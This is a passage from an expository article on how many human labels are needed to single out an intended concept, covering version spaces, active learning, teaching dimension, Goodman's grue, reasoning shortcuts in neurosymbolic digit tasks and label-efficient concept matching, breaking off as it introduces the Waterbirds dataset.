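# How few human labels pin down an intended concept among concepts that fit equally well

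## When several concepts fit the same labels

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to sort or score inputs from examples that people have labelled. People use the labels to convey a rule they have in mind, but a finite set of labels almost always fits more than one rule. A program can therefore learn a rule nobody intended, get every training example right, and later make mistakes on kinds of inputs that nobody thought to label. The number of labels needed to prevent this depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the program starts with before it sees any labels. Philosophers have argued over a version of this problem since David Hume.

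Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, give a very simple example. Suppose an image classifier is trained on red squares labelled "yes" and blue circles labelled "no". It could classify all of them correctly by shape or by colour. The two rules disagree on a blue square, which is a "yes" by shape and a "no" by colour, so if a person labels one blue square "yes", that rules out colour. Another thousand red squares would not help, because both rules label them "yes".

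Suppose the people giving the labels have shape in mind. Shape is then the *intended concept*, the rule they want the learner to adopt. Colour is a *rival concept*, a different rule that fits all the labels so far just as well. The *version space* is the set of all concepts under consideration that agree with every label given so far. It had two members before the blue square was labelled and one afterwards. The blue square is a *disambiguating example*, an input for which the remaining concepts imply different labels. Colour is also a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the people were labelling for.

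Even if nobody ever labels a blue square, the classifier will give some answer for one. That answer depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the labels equally well. Much of this bias depends on *salience*, meaning how readily a model picks up or relies on a feature, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that standard training tends to settle on the most salient features, and they cite a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for drains. It will then do badly on untreated patients, for whom doctors need it most.

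*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern statement of the problem. It calls a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Similarly, a concept is underspecified when the training data fits two or more concepts that behave differently on new inputs. The same problem arises in systems of equations with more unknowns than equations. It also arises in epidemics, where early case counts fit many combinations of how infectious a disease is and how long people stay infectious, and those combinations lead to very different forecasts of the peak.

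D'Amour and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. On ordinary test images from the ImageNet benchmark, the copies averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so that test gave almost no basis for choosing between them. On pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. ResNet-50 is an old network and the exact figures are dated, but the argument doesn't depend much on them, because any test drawn from the same source as the training data will fail to reveal this kind of difference.

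### Which differences a label can reach

Colour and shape agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Lee and colleagues place such rivals in a set containing every predictor whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small ε. Any amount of fresh test data from that distribution can barely separate these predictors. Lee and colleagues therefore compare them on a pool of unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model. They count two predictors as one if both give the same answers on the whole pool, which reduces an infinite set of functions to a finite list of answer patterns.

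In the example of the red squares and blue circles, suppose the pool holds one blue square and one red circle. The list then has four patterns, although the example seemed to have two. Besides shape and colour, there is "red or square", which gives "yes" on both items, and "red and square", which gives "no" on both. A "yes" for the blue square rules out colour and "red and square", but leaves both shape and "red or square". One label was enough before only because we considered no rules besides shape and colour.

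Some concepts agree on every possible input. "Divisible by two" and "ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" are different rules that give the same result for every whole number, and two neural networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. No label can distinguish such a pair, and none needs to if people care only about behaviour. This holds only when the concepts agree on every possible input, since two concepts that agree on every photograph taken so far may well disagree on one taken next year.

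Some concepts differ only by a renaming. Say a program has correctly sorted unlabelled pictures into two piles, but the pictures don't determine which pile people call "yes". Swapping the two names turns one solution into the other and leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Such a change is a *symmetry*, and adding information that only one rival fits is *symmetry breaking*. Here a single label is enough to break the symmetry. With more names there are more ways to swap them, and the swaps together form what mathematicians call a group.

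*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004), by the philosopher of science John Norton, offers a way to decide whether a renaming makes a real difference. Adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere in Newton's theory leaves the motion of every planet unchanged, so physicists treat the two descriptions as one. Two parallel flat surfaces also have descriptions that match sentence for sentence, but they are still two surfaces because they lie in different places in the space around them. For Norton, only a fact outside perfectly symmetrical descriptions can separate them. With labels, that fact is how people use the names. If someone is going to read "yes" and act on it, a learner with the names swapped is wrong about everything until a label corrects it, but the swap is not an error if nobody will ever read the names.

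### The fewest labels that could be enough

Counting gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed. If each label has r possible answers, k labels can come out in at most rᵏ different ways. Telling N concepts apart requires a different sequence of answers for each, so rᵏ must be at least N, and k must be at least log_r(N), rounded up. Information theory gives the same bound, because a label carries at most log₂(r) bits on average and singling out one of N equally likely concepts takes log₂(N) bits. Distinguishing 1,024 concepts takes at least 10 yes/no labels. With ten possible answers per label, it takes at least 4, since three labels can distinguish only 1,000 concepts.

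The floor assumes that whoever picks the inputs doesn't know the answer in advance. Reaching it also takes some luck, because each yes/no label has to cut the version space in half. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) starts from a case where this works perfectly. If 1,023 unlabelled points lie on a line and the rule is "no" up to some place and "yes" from there on, the change could happen in 1,024 places. The learner asks for the label of the middle point, sets aside the half that is now settled, and repeats this with the points that remain. After ten labels, the other 1,013 can be inferred. This is *active querying*, in which the learner chooses the inputs that a person labels, as opposed to labelling a random sample.

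Dasgupta shows that a very small change to the problem can make such a search impossible. In the example, m points lie on a circle, and the rule can be any straight line, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. One possible line leaves every point on the "no" side, and for each point there is another line that puts only that point on the "yes" side. To distinguish "all no" from "all no but one", the learner has to ask about all m points, whatever order it asks in.

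The average case is better, though not always. If every labelling that a line can produce around the circle is equally likely, the expected number of labels is again on the order of log m. But for rules that give "yes" on exactly d of the m points, with d at least 2 and m at least 2d, the average stays at m/8 or more under any strategy. In general, a learner can always ask for the label that splits the current version space most evenly. Dasgupta proved that with N equally likely rivals, this greedy strategy needs on average at most 4 ln(N) times as many labels as the best possible strategy. For 1,024 rivals that factor is about 28, which is too loose for estimating how many labels to collect.

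### Random labels and wrong labels

Most labelled data is a random sample of the available inputs, and most of it doesn't separate the rival concepts that matter. If two rivals differ on 1% of inputs, it takes 100 random labels on average to get one that distinguishes them. The average is a poor basis for planning, because a sample of that size can still miss. The chance that n random labels all miss is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 labels to bring that chance below 5%. If the rivals differ on one input in a thousand, the same 95% assurance takes 2,995 labels.

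If the concepts never differ on the inputs that the data source provides, no number of labels is enough to tell them apart, as with the red squares and blue circles. Collecting more data from that source helps only if it includes some inputs on which the concepts disagree, even if they are rare.

Choosing which inputs to label avoids most of this labelling, if someone knows where to look. Lee and colleagues also point out that random querying uses many labels on inputs where the candidates already agree. In experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they queried the inputs they were least certain about. A person or program still has to go through about a hundred unlabelled inputs to find one where the rival concepts disagree, and must have both concepts to compare. Going through unlabelled inputs takes little compute, so the exchange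 is usually a good one.

People also make labeling mistakes. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and we choose between two rivals by majority vote over n disambiguating labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of choosing the wrong rival is at most exp(−2n(0.5 − 0.2)²), or exp(−0.18n), which falls below 5% at n = 17. This bound is conservative, and under an exact binomial calculation the risk is already down to 3.3% with 7 labels. Both numbers count only disambiguating labels. If the rivals differ on 1% of inputs and we label inputs at random, we need about 1,700 labels in total to get 17 disambiguating ones.

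Labeling mistakes also raise the minimum number of labels needed. A yes/no label that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a label that is always right. Reliably picking one of 1,024 candidate concepts therefore takes about 36 labels instead of 10, even with ideal questions.

These calculations rely heavily on labelling errors being independent. If the labellers tend to go by colour, they will repeatedly mislabel the blue squares, and seventeen labels will make the wrong concept look very likely to be right.

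### When a teacher who knows the answer still needs every label

People who label data usually know which concept they intend, so they could choose inputs that help single it out. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992; journal version 1995) study how many labels this takes. They define a teaching sequence for a concept as a list of labelled examples that agrees with that concept and with no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the number of labels an ideal teacher, who always uses the shortest teaching sequence, needs for the hardest concept. The sequence has to work for any learner that sticks to concepts consistent with the examples. This stops teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which showing input number 7 means "concept number 7" whatever its label.

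A teacher who knows the intended concept can identify it with very few labels. Suppose objects have 20 yes/no attributes, and the concept is a rule such as "red, square and not striped", which requires or forbids some attributes and ignores the rest. There are about 3.5 billion such rules. The teacher first shows two objects that satisfy the rule and differ in all 17 irrelevant attributes, which proves that none of the 17 matters. The teacher then shows three objects that fail the rule, each made by flipping a different one of the three relevant attributes in the first object. These five labels are enough to identify the rule. The counting floor for 3.5 billion candidates is 32 labels, but it applies when whoever chooses the examples doesn't know the rule. A teacher does know it, so the choice of examples carries information in addition to the labels.

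The same framework also contains the worst possible case, a class made up of the concepts "only item 1", "only item 2" and so on up to "only item n", plus "no item". To teach "no item", a teacher can only label items "no", and each label rules out a single rival, so the teacher needs n labels. With 1,023 items, the class has 1,024 concepts, as many as in the search along the line, but the teacher needs 1,023 labels where the search needed 10. No class of that size can require more, because one label per rival is always enough. The example is less artificial than it looks, since anyone who wants to convey "never" rather than "only in this one case" is teaching "no item".

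Only one concept in the class, "no item", is hard to teach. Each of the others takes a single label, such as a "yes" on item 7 for "only item 7". Removing "no item" therefore lowers the teaching dimension from 1,023 to 1, and Goldman and Kearns prove that any class with the maximum teaching dimension contains a concept whose removal lowers it to 1. The removal barely helps a learner that has to pick its own inputs, because it may still need 1,022 labels to find the right item. Goldman and Kearns also show that, in the worst case, exact identification by queries never takes fewer labels than the teaching dimension.

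Richer classes can be hard to teach throughout. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) showed that quite short formulas built from "and" and "or", without any "not", have an exponential teaching dimension. This settled a question that Goldman and Kearns had left open.

All this is less discouraging than it seems, because the teaching dimension allows for every consistent learner, including one that always guesses an item nobody has labelled yet. In *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, Simon and Telle (2023) study a learner that starts with a probability for each concept and adopts the most probable one given the examples. If those probabilities are well chosen, the number of labels needed never exceeds the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its concepts can label in every possible combination. In the item example the VC dimension is 1,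 because no concept gives "yes" on two items. The learner assumes "no item" until it gets a "yes", so it needs no labels for "no item" and one label for any other concept.

With the same concepts and available examples, the preference reduces the worst case from 1,023 labels to one. The reduction depends on which preference the learner has, because a learner that ranks "no item" last still needs all 1,023 labels.

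### Grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (revised 2024) describes an extreme case of this problem, which uses the philosopher's invented colour word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. If every emerald examined before t is green, then every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the first implies that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

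The examples that would distinguish grue from green all lie in the future. If the next emerald after t turns out green, that version of grue is ruled out, but there is another version for every later date, so no finite set of observations can rule out all of them.

Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words are treated as basic. This was his answer to the common objection that grue is a cheat because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green doesn't. He defined *bleen* as blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words, a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or if it is not examined before t and is bleen, so the definition of green now mentions a date. Swapping the two pairs of words turns each set of definitions into the other, so nothing in their form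 favours green. Goodman's own solution relied on past use. People have made a great many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", and he held that where two hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better "entrenched" word takes precedence. This is an inductive bias, and Goodman offered it as a description of how people choose, without claiming any deeper justification.

Norton thinks the symmetry proves much less than Goodman supposed. It is perfect only if we consider nothing but the four colour words and the date. There are usually other facts that distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction can use them. For instance, someone who knows what makes emeralds green knows of no reason why it should depend on when a person looks. An opponent can translate that knowledge into grue-language too, and continue until all of science has been translated. Norton grants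 that this would restore the symmetry, but replies that the two descriptions may then be two notations for the same facts, with nothing for induction to choose between.

That is a good reply to Goodman, but it doesn't help labels rule out any more concepts, because a learner has to get the facts that break the symmetry from something other than labels on emeralds.

The same thing happens in a non-philosophical example with only ten inputs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer "yes" or "no" on ten inputs. If a learner treats them all as equally good candidates, each label on a new input removes exactly half of those that remain, which is ideal for the counting argument. Ten labels identify the rule. But after nine labels two rules remain, and they disagree about the tenth input, so the nine labels have given the learner no information about it. The learner has only stored the answers, and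 with infinitely many inputs it would never finish.

In the example of 1,023 points on a line, there were also 1,024 rivals and ten labels, but those ten labels fixed the answers for the other 1,013 points. This was possible because the learner considered only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²³ possible rules and had excluded the rest before anyone labelled a point. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) gave machine learning the word "bias" for whatever excludes those rules. Without a bias, no finite number of labels is enough, so a claim that ten labels will do, or one, is also a claim about the learner.

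## Digits whose names can be swapped

One source of bias is a rule people already know. Suppose a network has to read handwritten digits, but nobody tells it which digit any picture shows. Instead, people give it pairs of pictures along with the sum of the two digits, and a fixed program adds the digits the network reports. Training adjusts the network until the program's totals match the given sums. Researchers call such systems *neurosymbolic* because they join a neural network to a program that reasons with explicit rules. They hope the rule will force the network to read the digits correctly without anyone having to label them.

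A network trained to add digits can often get every sum right without reading the digits correctly. If every training pair sums to 3, for example, a network that reads each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 1 makes no errors in the sums. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of reading the inputs that gets the best possible score on the training data but doesn't match the true concepts. A "concept" in this literature is a single property, such as being a 4, so this section compares whole mappings from true digits to reported digits. The intended mapping maps every digit to itself.

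A shortcut does no harm as long as people use the digit reader only for the same sums, but it can cause errors when they reuse the reader for another task. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network can classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time. If engineers put the same network into an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians either.

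### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by checking every mapping from true concepts to reported concepts. They keep a mapping if, for every combination of concepts in the training data, the rule gives the same answer for the reported concepts as for the true ones. One of the mappings they keep is the intended one, and the rest are shortcuts. The count assumes that a picture fully determines its concepts, that the concepts fully determine the answer, and that training reaches the best possible score.

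The paper's smallest example has three bits, and the rule is whether the number of ones is odd. Of the eight combinations, four are odd and four are even. A network that processes the three bits together can map each even combination to any of the four even combinations and still satisfy the rule, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. The odd combinations give another 256, so 256 × 256 = 65,536 mappings fit. The training data already contains all eight combinations, so collecting more of it can't rule any of these mappings out.

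Several remedies shorten the list:

- The network must also be able to redraw the input from what it reports. This stops it from reporting two different combinations as the same one, and leaves 4! × 4! = 576 mappings.
- People label some of the combinations. Labels on three of the four even combinations and three of the four odd ones leave 16 mappings. With redrawing as well, only the intended mapping is left, because the last combination in each half has just one place to go.
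- One small network reads each bit separately, which researchers call *disentanglement*. Three zeros make an even combination, so the network has to read 0 as 0, and then two zeros and a one force it to read 1 as 1. This takes no labels on the bits.
- The network learns two rules at once. The sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4 also fit a network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Training on products too rules this out, because 1 × 3 is 3 and the shortcut gives 0 × 4.

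Reading each input separately prevented shortcuts in the simplest experiments. Marconato and colleagues used three systems: DeepProbLog, which computes the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rule; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use a logic where statements can be partly true. They trained each one until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers, both on the three bits and on the sums of all 100 pairs of digits. Between 83% and 100% of the runs learned a shortcut when the network read its inputs together, and none did when it read them separately. For the sums, this is because two pictures of the same digit c have the sum 2c, so a network that reads both the same way must read each as c.

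That argument needs pairs of equal digits in the training data. A harder task, MNIST-EvenOdd, takes its pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and includes only 16 of the 100 pairs. For the even digits the network sees only the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If it reads 4 as some digit a, it has to read 6 as 10 − a, 8 as 12 − a, 0 as a − 4 and 2 as a − 2. These are all digits whenever a lies between 4 and 9, so there are six ways to read the even digits. The odd digits have six as well, and no pair mixes odd with even, so 36 mappings fit. (Marconato and colleagues give 49, but their equations have only 36 solutions.)

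Only two of the 36 mappings keep all ten digits distinct. One is the intended mapping, and the other swaps 4 with 9, 6 with 1, 8 with 3, 0 with 5 and 2 with 7. The other 34 merge digits, for instance by mapping both 0 and 5 to 0.

Two labels should be enough in principle, because a label for 4 settles all the even digits and a label for 9 settles all the odd ones. Marconato and colleagues supplied labels for the 4s and 9s, but none of the three systems they trained learned all the digits. They measured the concept F1, a score that counts both missed and false detections, averaged over the digits. Semantic Loss reached 21.5%, and the other two systems stayed below 1%. A network that had learned to read only 4 and 9 would score about 20%, so those two systems hadn't learned even the labeled digits. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the training for accuracy on the sums, which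 a shortcut also gets right.

Adding an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often, improved results a lot. With the same labels, DeepProbLog then reached 88.0% and Logic Tensor Networks 98.6%, but Semantic Loss only 41.5%. Two labels single out the right mapping among the perfect solutions, but training may still not find it.

The lists also get much longer outside arithmetic. In BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes, a network predicts 21 yes/no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and a program derives which actions are allowed. For just the rules on driving forward and stopping, the counting formula gives about 10⁶⁹¹ mappings when the network predicts the concepts together. With concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on this task rose from 39.4% to 60.5%, while its score on the actions fell slightly, from 71.4% to 68.2%.

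### Two labels for four digits

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a case that is small enough to list in full. It has only the digits 0 to 3. Write n0 for the digit that the network reports for pictures of a 0, n1 for the digit it reports for pictures of a 1, and so on. The rules are n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3. The mapping must also be one-to-one, meaning that the network never reports two different digits as the same. Eight mappings fit:

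| Mapping | n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| H | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A human label on one picture of a 0 rules out C to H. With n0 = 0, the first rule forces n3 = 3, and the other pair can take the values 1 and 2 in either order. A label on a picture of a 1 then rules out B, leaving only the intended mapping in the version space.

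After a label on a 0, a label on a 3 adds nothing, because the rule already determines it. If people label pictures at random and the four digits are equally common, they need three labels on average, since each picture after the first has an even chance of coming from the pair that is already determined. The example assumes that the network outputs the same digit for every picture of a 0, so a label on one 0 applies to all of them.

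Takemura and colleagues contrast this with three digits in a circle, where the step after 2 leads back to 0. The rules are that n1 is one step after n0 and n2 is one step after n1. Three mappings fit these rules, taking the digits (0, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1). Each mapping gives every digit a different value from the other two, so one label on any picture is enough to identify the intended mapping.

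### What a label leaves free

The two examples differ because of their symmetries. An *automorphism* of a set of rules is a renaming of the digits that turns every mapping that fits the rules into one that also fits. Doing two automorphisms in a row gives another automorphism, and each can be undone by an automorphism, so they form a group, the *automorphism group*. In the circle example, this group has three members: leaving the digits alone, moving each one step, and moving each two steps. The *orbit* of a mapping is the set of all mappings that the group can turn it into. The rotations turn the intended mapping into each of the other two, so all three belong to one orbit.

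Trying every swap of two digits can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that no swap works in a set of rules without shortcuts, but no swap works in the circle either, and it has two shortcuts.

With four digits, the automorphism group has eight members, including the swap of 0 with 3, the swap of 1 with 2, and renamings that exchange the two pairs. Takemura and colleagues say the circle needs so few labels because it has a single orbit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the four digits also have a single orbit, since the eight renamings turn mapping A into every other mapping in the table, yet they need two labels.

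A label rules out exactly those renamings that move the labelled digit. A rotation of the circle moves every digit, so one label rules out all the rotations. Swapping 1 with 2 leaves 0 in place, so a label on a 0 can't rule out that swap. In both examples, the number of labels needed is the size of the smallest set of digits in which every renaming moves at least one digit, apart from the renaming that changes nothing.

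This is also why independent parts of a problem each need their own label. Takemura and colleagues draw a line between two digits whenever both appear in the same rule. In the four-digit example, lines connect 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, but no line connects the two pairs. The network can flip either pair without affecting the other, so a label in one pair doesn't stop the other from flipping. If the rules were instead that 0 and 9 sum to 9, 1 and 8 sum to 9, and so on, the ten digits would form five separate pairs and need five labels.

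Separate parts don't always cause shortcuts, though. Another task, MNIST-Half, has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. No rule connects the digits 0 and 1 with the digits 2, 3 and 4, but the intended mapping is still the only one-to-one mapping that fits. A part needs its own label only if the network can rearrange it without breaking a rule.

### Limits on the number of labels

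Suppose there are r digits and k + 1 one-to-one mappings fit. Call a digit disputed if at least two of the mappings differ on it. By the label-query theorem of Takemura and colleagues, finding the intended mapping takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and at most one label for each disputed digit. The lower limit is the counting bound from the previous section. The upper limit holds because the mappings agree on every other digit. For the four digits, the limits are 2 and 4, and for the circle they are 1 and 3. In both examples, the lower limit is enough.

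Many sets of rules leave more than one mapping that fits. When ten digits form five pairs that each sum to 9, 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 one-to-one mappings fit. The lower limit is 4 labels, but the task needs 5. In the worst case, no rule is useful and all 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings of ten digits fit. The lower limit is then 7 labels, but finding the right mapping takes 9. A tenth label is never needed, because only one digit is left after nine. The theorem's upper limit is therefore always one label too high for one-to-one mappings.

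A good strategy is to ask about the digit for which the remaining mappings give the largest number of different readings. Each answer removes at least one rival, so this never takes more than k labels. But it requires a list, or at least a good sample, of the mappings that fit, which can be hard to find. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone given a shortcut can quickly confirm that it obeys the rules, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof, for every set of rules without shortcuts, that none exists.

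Their argument turns any logical formula into a set of rules whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true. A method that could always check quickly for shortcuts could therefore also quickly recognise every formula that can't be true, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard as checking whether there are any.

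These results are about the worst case, but checking was quick in practice. Takemura and colleagues tested eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, and their solver took less than 0.6 seconds on each, although it stopped counting at 10,000 mappings. They also ran a repair program that fixes the network's outputs to their intended values, one at a time, until no shortcut remains. Each fix supplies the same information as a label. They didn't assume that mappings are one-to-one when running these repairs.

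| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among one-to-one mappings | Outputs fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
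| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The equations for MNIST-EvenOdd have 36 solutions, which matches the 35 shortcuts plus the intended solution. The number of fixes also matches the number of labels, at two each. In the arithmetic tasks, the rules remove the need for most labels. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the rules saved no labels because the repair had to fix every output.

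This may be too pessimistic. The repair program doesn't search for the smallest set of fixes, and Takemura and colleagues represented each of the last four tasks with only two to eight made-up examples. A full training set might rule out more mappings and couldn't add any. The failure on SDD-OIA is also less worrying than it looks. It must come from the repair program, because fixing all 21 outputs would leave a single mapping by definition.

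### One labelled picture per digit

Two labels were enough in theory on MNIST-EvenOdd, but far from enough in training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get much better results by changing how the network uses its labels. Their network maps each picture to a point in a high-dimensional space. A digit's *prototype* is the average of the points for its labelled pictures, or the single point if only one picture is labelled. For a new picture, the network gives each digit a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the picture's point to that digit's prototype. Training on the sums is unchanged.

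Using prototypes changes what the network learns from unlabelled pictures. In an ordinary network, an unlabelled picture affects training only through errors in satisfying the rule, and a shortcut makes no such errors. With prototypes, the same errors mostly move a picture relative to the prototypes already close to it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate this for a picture of a dog, under rules such as "dogs and cats are mammals". The error signals for dog, cat, duck and shark are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005. In an ordinary network, all four are about 1.0 regardless of similarity.

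With one labelled item per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd (ten labelled items) and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic (nine), where the network has to recognise the shapes and colours of simple figures. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks improved about as much.

Some of this gain comes from the labels alone. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary networks on the same labelled items, plus more than 150 altered copies of them, before training on the rules. With this pretraining, DeepProbLog reached 55% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 91% on Kand-Logic. The prototypes therefore made a large difference for the digits but added only three points for the shapes and colours.

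The earlier remedies can do as well as prototypes on the digits, but they need many more labels. DeepProbLog reached 98% with redrawing, the entropy penalty, and labels on every 4 and 9 in the training data. Semantic Loss reached only 35% with the same help, compared with 98% with prototypes and ten labels.

The theory behind the method assumes what Andolfi and Giunchiglia call separability, which means that all pictures of the same digit lie closest to the same prototype and different digits lie closest to different prototypes. A digit's prototype may be the wrong one, but the pictures still form one cluster per digit, so the network can only be wrong about the clusters' names. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled picture per digit then removes as many shortcuts as labelling all the pictures would.

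Handwritten digits cluster well because most 4s look more like other 4s than like 9s. Driving scenes are harder. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 frames with labels for all 21 concepts (2,646 yes/no labels), and concept F1 rose only from 8% to 16%. A frame with an obstacle on the left can look like almost any other frame, so a lack of clusters could explain the weak result, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

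The method also depends on a label for nearly every concept. If a concept has no labelled item, the program places its prototype at random near the average of the others. On Kand-Logic, leaving out one concept lowered DeepProbLog's score from 94% to 65%, and leaving out two lowered it to 42%. By the counting argument, the last name should follow from the others by elimination, but the network evidently didn't infer it.

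### Matching learned variables to human concepts

People can also add the labels after a model has finished learning. *Causal representation learning* is a family of methods that try to recover the quantities that produced a set of unlabelled data. For rendered images, these might be an object's position, its rotation and the colour of the light. Under suitable assumptions, the methods recover these quantities, but in an unknown order and each on an unknown scale. One output might track the colour of the light and another the object's height, but the images alone don't determine which is which. The outputs have the same kind of symmetry as the digits, with d! possible orders for d outputs.

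*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) uses labelled examples to work out which learned variable matches which concept. Each example is one input with a person's value for every concept. For each concept, the method fits a regression that predicts the person's values from all the learned variables, with a penalty (the *group lasso*) that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. The variable with the largest remaining coefficients is the best match. Two concepts may have the same best match, so the final step chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total coefficient size.

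If the learned variables had the same scales as the human concepts and there were no noise, a single example with a different value for each concept would settle the order. The extra examples are there to deal with noise and unknown scales. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the linear version of the method estimates the coefficients to within an error E if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

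n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

Here d is the number of variables, p is the number of coefficients for each variable, σ is the size of the noise, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The constant c depends on how strongly the learned variables correlate with each other, and the proof requires these correlations to be below 1/14. The order is correct if E is less than half the size of the true coefficients.

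In the formula for the required number of labelled examples, the number of variables appears only inside a logarithm. With one coefficient per variable and a 5% risk, going from 10 variables to 1,000 raises the requirement by a factor of only 1.8. Even for ten variables, though, the formula gives about 2,500 labelled examples if the noise is a tenth the size of the signal and correlations are at most 1/28.

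Far fewer labelled examples were usually enough in experiments. On rendered images of 3D objects, the linear method matched 34% of the variables wrongly with 20 labelled examples, 3% with 100, and none with 1,000. The results depended heavily on how well the earlier, unsupervised step had worked. On simulated data with ten variables, 20 examples were enough to match the outputs of one representation learner, but with another, 20% of the matches were still wrong with 100 examples and 2% with 1,000. Each of these examples contains a label for every concept, so 100 examples with ten concepts means 1,000 labels.

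This kind of matching assumes that every human concept has its own learned variable, so it fails if the model has merged two concepts. The network that learned from sums to classify both 0 and 2 as 1 is an example. Labeling one 0 and one 2 is enough to reveal the problem, but neither renaming the output nor adding more labels can separate the two digits. The method of Fokkema and colleagues would still return a one-to-one assignment, because its final step always does, and the only warning would be a poor fit for some of the concepts. The opposite problem, in which a concept is spread over a group of learned variables, is easier, and their method has a version for it.

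Merged concepts are common, at least in the tasks with digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, 34 of the 36 mappings that fit the sums merge some digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia scored how much trained networks merged digits, with 0 meaning no merging. Ordinary networks scored between 0.67 and 0.79, and networks with prototypes scored 0. Ten labels could keep the digits apart in the prototype networks because those networks used the labels during training. Using the same labels only to name an ordinary network's outputs after training would have left the merged digits merged.

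## The bird or the background behind it

In the digit tasks, explicit rules made it possible to list every rival. Nobody can list all the ways to sort a set of photographs correctly, so researchers build sets with at least one rival that they know in advance. A widely used one is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *ExMap* (2024), waterbirds are seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards, and all other species are landbirds.

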